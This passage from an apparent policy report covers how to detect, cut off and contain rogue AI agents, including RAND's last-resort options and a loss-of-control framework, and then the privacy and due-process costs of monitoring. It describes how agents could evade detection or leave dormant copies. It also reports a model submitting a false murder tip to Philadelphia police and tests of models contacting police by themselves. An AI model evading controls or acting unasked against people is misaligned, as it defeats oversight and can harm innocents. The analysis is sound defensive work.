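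Police could remove Emotet from so many computers because they had taken control of the channel through which it received updates. The same method would not work on an AI agent that takes no outside instructions, because it has no such channel. Emotet later returned, which is a reason to keep searching for other copies of a harmful system, and for the people behind it, even after every known copy is gone.

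### Finding agents from network activity

In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that queried a language model for commands to execute while it ran. Defenders can look for such queries in network traffic. If a computer that controls a factory's pumps starts sending requests to an AI service, something is probably wrong. The same requests from an office computer are weak evidence of an attack, because so much ordinary software now uses AI. If the malicious software included its own model, there would be no requests to detect.

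Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect offensive agents to be harder to detect than ordinary attacks. Older malware behaves much the same way on every computer, so defenders who have identified it on one can recognise it on others. An agent can vary its methods, blend in with a company's own agents, and divide its work among several models and services. It may also attack many organisations at once and overwhelm the people who investigate alarms.

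One proposal is to use several layers of detection, on the expectation that any single one will fail. Even a weak detector can be useful if an attack takes many steps. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models completed simulated break-ins that took 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 1% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would complete all 32 steps unnoticed 72% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, this falls to 19%. Defenders who missed one step may well miss similar ones, though, so the real improvement would be smaller.

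Honeypots are perhaps the most promising proposal for a rare threat. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake database server, that no legitimate user has reason to visit. This largely avoids false alarms, because almost every visitor is either an intruder or someone who has made a mistake. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents, since very little is known about how agents behave in real attacks. A honeypot can't detect an agent that never visits it, so it gives no estimate of how many agents there are.

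The report also recommends using AI to sort alarms and requiring agents to carry identifiers when they connect to critical infrastructure. A water company, for example, could then treat an agent without an identifier as suspicious.

### Cutting off servers, names and money

Once defenders know where an agent is, several companies may be able to interrupt it.

| Company | What it can cut off | What may continue |
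|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The server the agent runs on | Copies on other servers |
| Domain registry | The name that leads to the agent's website | The server, which can still answer at its numeric address |
| Payment service | Money from victims, or money for renting servers | Anything the operator has already paid for |
| ISP | The connection to a home or office | The agent, if it has another connection |

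The registry and the hosting company should act at the same time. If the registry suspends a domain name on Monday and the hosting company acts on Wednesday, the operator has two days to move the agent. The hosting company should also copy the server's disk before shutting it down, because the disk may show where other copies of the agent are.

Cutting off payments works best against operators who want money. The dating studio could switch to another company's model if it lost access to Claude, but it could not make money from its apps unless customers could buy credits. Payment companies used this power when they pressed the model-sharing site Civitai to ban models of real people. They have much less influence over an operator who pays in cryptocurrency, or one who owns the hardware and isn't selling anything.

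All of these companies can also harm bystanders. For example, an ISP that blocks one internet address may also block thousands of unrelated websites that share it.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. In its framework, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

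AI systems might cause harm by accident, without trying to defeat their human operators. For example, trading agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a market before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, meaning automatic interruptions that are prepared in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range.

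In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it and may wait for a temporary restriction to end. One proposal is to escalate restrictions in stages, with each stage requiring more senior approval than the last. Authorities would keep every restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He sorts both kinds of case into three classes, according to how much disruption the incident justifies.

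| Class | Disruption justified | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Serious limits on networks or computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Shutting networks, denying access to computing power |
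| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between them | Shutting down power and production |

The attack on Hugging Face would be Class 0 at most, because OpenAI could stop its own agents without limiting anyone else's network. Gruetzemacher thinks Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be so destructive.

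Circuit breakers can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that ended stock trading for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breaker is compromised. This would prevent an attacker from keeping a system connected by disabling its breaker, but an attacker could cause an outage by damaging it.

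After containing a system, authorities also need to remove it before they reconnect the network. If a copy survives, the threat returns, as happened with Emotet. In an accidental case, removing the threat may only require switching off whatever let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on people's own devices, so Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and checking them before they return to normal. The surest method would be to replace the networks and computers, which he thinks unlikely unless the damage had been enormous.

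The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm what kind it is. Gruetzemacher says the response should work even if those steps go badly, but it is hard to see how, because officials have to know the kind of incident to choose a column and a row. In the first hours, a swarm of agents copying one another's mistakes could look much like a system carrying out a plan.

### Three last resorts

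Some of the most extreme measures come from RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes a catastrophic threat from an AI system that has spread around the world. He considers three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice.

**Shutting down the internet.** Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government would have to control them all at once.

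Attacking the system that turns website names into numeric addresses might be easier. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numeric addresses directly.

Physically cutting the internet is even harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some routes would survive.

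Any of these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of power and water systems. They would also leave the AI in place, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that can destroy electronics. It is strong enough to be of use over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take

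0.1 × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces it about tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

Proposals for specialised counter-AI include programs that copy themselves widely to use up the computing power a rogue system needs, and an AI that hunts down the rogue system and deletes it. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to succeed, so people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI that authorities had already contained.

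Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He thinks counter-AI has relatively better prospects, but it doesn't exist yet. He recommends planning with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a situation. His pessimism is about one country acting worldwide. If authorities know which data centres to target, he thinks cutting power to them would probably be better than using a pulse. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

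### False alarms and the cost of waiting

An automatic shutdown of a national network would need an extremely low false alarm rate. A monitor that checks the network once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks would shut it down by mistake about every two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes.

Waiting for confirmation can be just as dangerous if the problem is growing fast. At Code-Red's early growth rate, 100 infected computers became about 450 in half an hour and 2,000 in an hour.

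Whether to shut down immediately or check the alarm first depends on how much defenders would lose while they check. In a hypothetical example, a regional shutdown costs $2 billion, and officials think there is a 30% chance that an alarm is real. If a real attack would do an extra $500 million of damage in the next hour, waiting that long costs $150 million on average. Shutting down immediately has a 70% chance of being a mistake, which costs $1.4 billion on average. Officials should therefore wait if they can verify the alarm within an hour. But if a real attack would do $6 billion of extra damage in that hour, waiting costs $1.8 billion on average, and they should shut down immediately.

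A temporary, limited restriction can make it safer to wait while people check an alarm before ordering anything more drastic. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact new ones. If every computer had this limit, it could slow a worm by up to ten times without much effect on most legitimate users. In the example with 100 infected computers, about 135 would be infected after an hour instead of 2,000. The same approach could work for AI agents, for example by limiting how many new servers or accounts one agent can use in an hour.

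Preparation also reduces delay. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national-security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted faster analysis of what was happening, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written beforehand.

### Acting across borders

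The Code-Red simulations and the Emotet takedown both suggest that isolating harmful AI systems requires international cooperation. An agent can rent a server in another country in minutes, while a formal request for that country's legal help can take months. Each country would need someone who can answer a warning at any hour, legal power to order a hosting company or ISP to act, and a way to check the evidence. Countries would also have to agree on when to lift restrictions, or one could reconnect an infected network while another was still cleaning its own.

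Countries in the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already keep 24-hour contact points that can help preserve computer data for an investigation. But preserving data does not stop an AI agent, and China is not a member of the convention.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which model providers, cloud companies and others around the world would share warnings and coordinate their responses. Gruetzemacher goes further and calls for agreements, negotiated in advance, on shutting systems down in several countries at once and cutting the links between them. The most ambitious proposal is the international "off switch" described in *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Countries would together build the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which they could later use to halt the development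 of the most advanced systems.

Distrust is a serious obstacle to all of these plans. A government may suspect sabotage if a rival urgently asks it to switch off one of its own data centres. The rival may be unwilling to share its best evidence, because doing so could reveal how it spies on foreign networks.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with further talks. If American agents accidentally broke into Chinese government systems, the US government could use the channel to tell China that the breach was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But a warning does not oblige the other government to disconnect anything. To contain an agent together, both governments would need officials on call who could order a data centre offline, and would have to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies the order.

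## What monitoring and isolation cost in privacy, speech and due process

Monitoring and isolation also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Fraud-detection software has to scan honest customers' conversations, and a false alarm can make someone lose an account or send police to their home. Human-rights law and public-health ethics offer a test for when such harms are acceptable.

### The test for restricting rights

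The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects privacy, free speech and fair trials. It also lets governments restrict some rights for reasons such as public safety. AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles* came from a meeting in Siracusa, Italy, in spring 1984, where 31 experts in international law met to work out how far such restrictions may go. Public-health authorities have since used the principles to judge quarantines.

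The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) require that a clear and public law already authorise any restriction on rights. The restriction must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing injury, and be proportionate to that aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that it meets a pressing need and nothing less restrictive would work. The government has to justify the restriction, use it only for its stated purpose and let people challenge abuses.

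A national emergency can justify suspending some rights, but under stricter rules. The danger must be actual or imminent, the legislature must regularly review whether the suspension is still necessary, and the government must end it as soon as possible. Fear of a potential danger is not enough, which makes it harder to justify emergency powers against AI disasters that have not happened yet.

The treaty binds governments, so a company that scans its own service does not breach it, but a government that orders the scanning must pass the test. Public-health ethics applies to both companies and governments. *AI Governance* points to the World Health Organization's 2017 guidance on surveillance, which balances the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. Equity is a useful addition to the legal test because a measure can be proportionate on average while most of its false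 alarms fall on one group, such as people who write in a language the detector handles badly.

Aggregate statistics on AI use and the scanning of every private conversation come out very differently.

| Requirement | Aggregate statistics on use | Scanning every private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A published rule can easily describe it | Needs a precise law on what the software looks for |
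| Legitimate aim | Learning which harms are growing | Preventing serious crimes |
| Necessity | Few gentler ways to get the same information | Doubtful if scanning only suspects would work |
| Proportionality | Small intrusion if the groups are large | Everyone loses some privacy to catch very few people |
| Time limit | Occasional review is probably enough | Needs an expiry date and regular review |

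How much monitoring intrudes on privacy can depend on how it is done. Statistics about very small groups can identify people, and scanning is less intrusive if software immediately discards everything harmless. Most chatbot providers already run classifiers on conversations. This is easier to defend than scanning messages between two friends, because chatbot users know they are writing to a company's service, although people also tell chatbots things they tell nobody else.

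### Europe's scanning of private messages

Starting in 2021, an exception to the European Union's privacy rules let messaging companies voluntarily scan on a large scale for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the exception expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament would not extend it.

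The exception returned in July. IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* reports that 314 members of parliament voted to reject its revival and 276 voted against rejecting it, but rejection required 361 votes. Parliament won a significant restriction that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, a person must also check a suspected case before a company may report it to the authorities.

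Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* reports that independent analyses, including one for the European Parliament, found that detection software recognises known abuse images accurately but cannot yet find new ones reliably enough. New images are harder because the software has to infer what they show, whereas it can match a known image by its hash.

Police figures suggest that many reports do not identify a crime. In 2020 Irish police received 4,192 reports through the American clearing house for abuse material. They confirmed such material in 852 of them (20%), while at least 471 (11%) contained innocent content, such as pictures of children on a beach. Germany's federal police found that about 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 did not concern a crime under German law. These figures show that police received a lot of private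 material about people who had committed no crime, but they are not error rates for the software, because national laws differ and some reports contain too little information to judge.

The benefit is also hard to measure. When Facebook stopped scanning in Europe during a legal gap in early 2021, reports about EU users fell by 58% over about 18 weeks. The drop shows that scanning produces reports, but not how many children scanning protects. In 2023 the European Commission evaluated the exception and could not say definitively whether it was proportionate, because companies and governments had supplied incomplete data.

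Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, they had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the rules. They had not agreed on whether companies could look for new images and grooming, or whether scanning should target only particular suspects with a judge's approval. On the evidence so far, scanning for known images is much easier to justify than scanning for new ones.

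### When to call the police

AI companies also have to decide when a user's conversation is alarming enough to report. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated calling the police, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

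OpenAI's rule at the time for reporting users to police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company argued against reporting too many people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also relaying the Journal, says that OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year, and that its investigators wanted to make far more while its lawyers argued for users' privacy.

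British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports the province's claim that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police, but managers refused. The province says one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's conversations and has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that Canadian courts should hear them.

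It is hard to know what a call would have achieved. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental-health concerns, and the attack came about eight months after the alarm. The risk may have been credible in June 2025 without being imminent. If so, the rule was as much at fault as OpenAI's application of it. The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the attacker.

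OpenAI now says it would have referred the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still uses the words "imminent and credible" but no longer requires a user to state the target, means and timing. Trained staff review what the software flags, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a pace at least 26 times the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many of that quarter's referrals led to charges or what the earlier numbers were. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing how many referrals turn out to be mistaken.

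Two known cases in which OpenAI reported a user had different outcomes. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying USA Today, reports that OpenAI told the FBI and that local police then checked on the woman. She had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies. In Brazil, authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported that he had discussed killing his son, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

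In both cases investigators received only the user's half of the conversation, according to a deputy in Florida and the lawyer in Brazil. This matters for a fair trial because a court that sees only the user's messages cannot tell which ideas came from the chatbot. Mint describes how ChatGPT played along for hours with a Texas teenager's fantasies about a school shooting, even suggesting where to enter the building. Handing over both sides of the conversation would not delay investigators.

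A looser threshold for reporting users to police would miss fewer attackers, but it would also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting. Providers could reduce this conflict by first taking other steps, such as investigating a worrying account more closely before banning it or checking whether the user had opened another.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

OpenAI's referrals pass through human reviewers, but an agent with web access can contact the police by itself. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model entered a false report of seeing someone matching a description near the scene, along with a request for the police to get in touch.

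The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not cover ordinary forms. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The police email system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it and the measured harm was close to zero. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* quotes the department as saying that any tip is only "a lead to assess". If the spam filter had let it through, detectives might still have wasted time or questioned an innocent person, and many such tips would make genuine anonymous witnesses harder to believe.

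A model might also report what appears to be a real crime. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discusses tests in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police when users asked for something that might be illegal. The paper predicts that lawmakers will insist on such reporting once they know models can do it. If they do, the European rule that a person must check each case first would be an obvious minimum, because a model can mistake someone writing a crime novel for a criminal.

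### A court order to keep deleted chats

Conversations that a provider stores for one reason may become useful to someone else. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence.

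The order covered free users and most individual subscribers, but not customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would delete their chats, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

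There is no public evidence that anyone leaked or misused the saved conversations. But for more than four months, people who pressed "delete" did not get the deletion OpenAI had promised. The case was not about safety, but a large archive kept to help catch criminals could face the same kind of request.

### Mistaken bans

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as possible abuse. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that Google closed his account and alerted the authorities after a human reviewed the case. He lost his email, photographs and phone number. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

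No database contained the pictures, so this is the kind of error the European studies warn about. It also shows how much harm a ban can do when one company provides many services. Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious, but a small business whose software depends on the chatbot could lose its income.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common such errors are. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. In that earlier period, it granted about 3% of appeals. That could mean that its bans are accurate, that wrongly banned users struggle to prove their innocence, or that many appeals come from people who know they broke the rules. An independent reviewer could distinguish these possibilities by rechecking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

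### Does monitoring deter lawful use?

People who expect to be watched may avoid lawful subjects. The best evidence predates chatbots and comes from studies of online behavior after June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles then fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined 282 search terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for words they thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

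Neither study was a controlled experiment, and interest in terrorism may have been declining anyway, but both suggest that some people stopped reading about lawful subjects. Monitoring by a company might deter people less than monitoring by a government, or it might deter them more, because a conversation with a chatbot can be far more intimate than a search. Nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after study of chatbot users. Such a study could compare their behavior before and after OpenAI's disclosures about police referrals.

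If monitoring discouraged people from confiding in chatbots, it would matter most for those who need help. Someone with violent thoughts who stops confiding in a chatbot does not become safer, and the provider can no longer direct them to a crisis line. The clearest precedent comes from Seoul, where many people feared that a Covid test would expose them, so the city had to offer anonymous tests.

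### Bostrom's case for near-total monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies could justify far more monitoring than the measures discussed here. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

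Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Few countries have nuclear weapons because making them takes rare materials and large factories. He imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make one at home from glass, a metal object and a battery. Some people would always want to use one. Banning the recipe would not help once it was widely known, and deterrence would not stop people who were willing to die.

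The argument has three steps. First, if technology keeps developing, it may eventually reach such a capability. Second, the world cannot currently cope with one, because police cannot reliably prevent crimes planned in private, countries cannot reliably act together, and people's motives vary enormously. Third, civilisation would probably be devastated unless it changed those conditions, and for easily made weapons the most direct change is extremely effective preventive policing.

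An invented calculation shows how effective it would have to be. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be 800 of them among eight billion people. If police stopped each one independently with probability q, the chance of stopping them all would be

q⁸⁰⁰

If monitoring has a 99% chance of stopping each person, the chance of stopping everyone is about 0.03%. Raising that to 90% would require a success rate per person, q, of about 99.987%. Moderate monitoring would therefore be almost useless, which is why Bostrom considers an extreme version. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious.

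Bostrom argues that avoiding the devastation a black ball would cause would be a strong reason for monitoring, to be weighed against other reasons. He does not claim to know that a black ball exists, and he does not recommend building a monitoring system now.

Abuse of power is the most serious of those. A government that could see everything could identify every opponent. Bostrom accepts that building such a system creates a risk even if it is never used. He proposes dividing control so that the system operates only with the permission of several independent parties and each official sees only what they need. That would make abuse by one person harder, but it would not stop the parties from colluding or a government from replacing them.

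Abuse of surveillance would be permanent if the government responsible could never be replaced. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian governments weakened partly because new leaders had less conviction and could see freer countries doing better. A worldwide government with complete surveillance would have no outside rival and could remove reformers early. Bostrom also counts permanent global tyranny among the worst possible outcomes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such tyranny is more likely than the catastrophe surveillance is meant to prevent, and nobody has good evidence for either probability.

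Dangerous people would be so rare that nearly all alarms would be false, as they are for detectors of much milder misuse. Bostrom would have people review alarms before anyone acts on them. But reviewers who dismiss enough alarms to spare the innocent will sometimes dismiss a real one, and in the example they must miss no more than about one dangerous person in 7,700.

Governments could also control the technology instead of watching everyone. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and the largest AI models need thousands of advanced chips, so governments can monitor materials and equipment. Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that the world could reliably give up a useful technology for good. Under the Siracusa test, governments must use the narrower measure first wherever it would work. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone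 is therefore strongest for a weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and already widely known, and nothing AI systems have done so far comes close to such a weapon.

The principles also rule out emergency measures against a merely potential danger. Bostrom would presumably reply that waiting for an actual danger could be fatal. This is a good reason to plan ahead and study less intrusive defences, but a weak reason for universal monitoring now, because its harms would begin immediately.

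### Six safeguards

Ordinary monitoring also needs limits. Most slow an investigation somewhat, though not always at the moment when speed matters.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Leaks and misuse of stored records | None at first, but later investigators may find nothing |
| Purpose limits | Use of safety data for unrelated ends | A new use needs new authority, which can take months |
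| Judicial approval | Searches without good grounds | Hours or days, unless emergencies are exempt |
| Independent audit | Hidden errors and abuse | Almost none, because it usually comes afterwards |
| Notice and appeal | Lasting damage from mistakes | Little, unless notice comes first and lets an offender escape |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | None until the date, then possibly a gap |

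Data minimisation works best when nobody collects the data. England's contact-tracing app, for example, had no central list of contacts for police to request. Deleting data later is weaker protection because a court can order a company to stop deleting it, as one did with OpenAI and ChatGPT users' data.

Limits on how collected data may be used have a mixed record. Singapore's government promised to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, but police used it in a murder case. A limit written into law is harder to abandon than a minister's promise. A company's policy offers even less protection, since a court can override it.

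Judicial review can become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves national-security surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications, though it also made the government change some applications. Companies are a second check. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for the content of conversations, but to only one of ten emergency requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that requests of all kinds rose from 309 in that period to 794 in the next six months, so staff will have less time for each unless the team grows.

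Requiring court approval for scanning messages has proved difficult in Europe. In mobilenet.cz's *Evropský parlament prodloužil výjimku pro Chat Control*, one member of the European Parliament said Parliament's March 2026 position allowed scanning only of suspects and only with a court's permission. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament later dropped the demand because it accepted that court approval would be hard to impose. Court approval is much better suited to a search of one person's account than to software that checks millions of messages a day.

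Audits have found abuses that other safeguards missed. A court opinion made public in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times over several years. The bureau tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans' information fell from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The audits changed the bureau's behaviour, but only after many people's privacy had been harmed. AI companies still choose what outside investigators may examine, so investigators are less likely to discover comparable abuses there.

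Appeals help only people who know what happened to them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill in an appeal form, and many can still export their data, which limits the damage from a mistake. In the EU, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes a formal complaint process and independent dispute settlement for certain moderation decisions. These routes cover a company's decision to restrict an account or content, but give little help to a person the company has reported to the police. That person may first learn of the report when officers arrive. Giving advance notice could endanger a victim, but the company could usually tell the reported person once the investigation ends.

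Expiry dates force lawmakers to revisit a decision. The EU's temporary scanning exception was due to end in August 2024. Lawmakers extended it to April 2026, let it lapse for about sixteen weeks, then revived it until April 2028. It will be almost seven years old by then. The deadline gave Parliament the leverage to exclude encrypted messages. Permanent rules would remove that leverage unless they included a review date.
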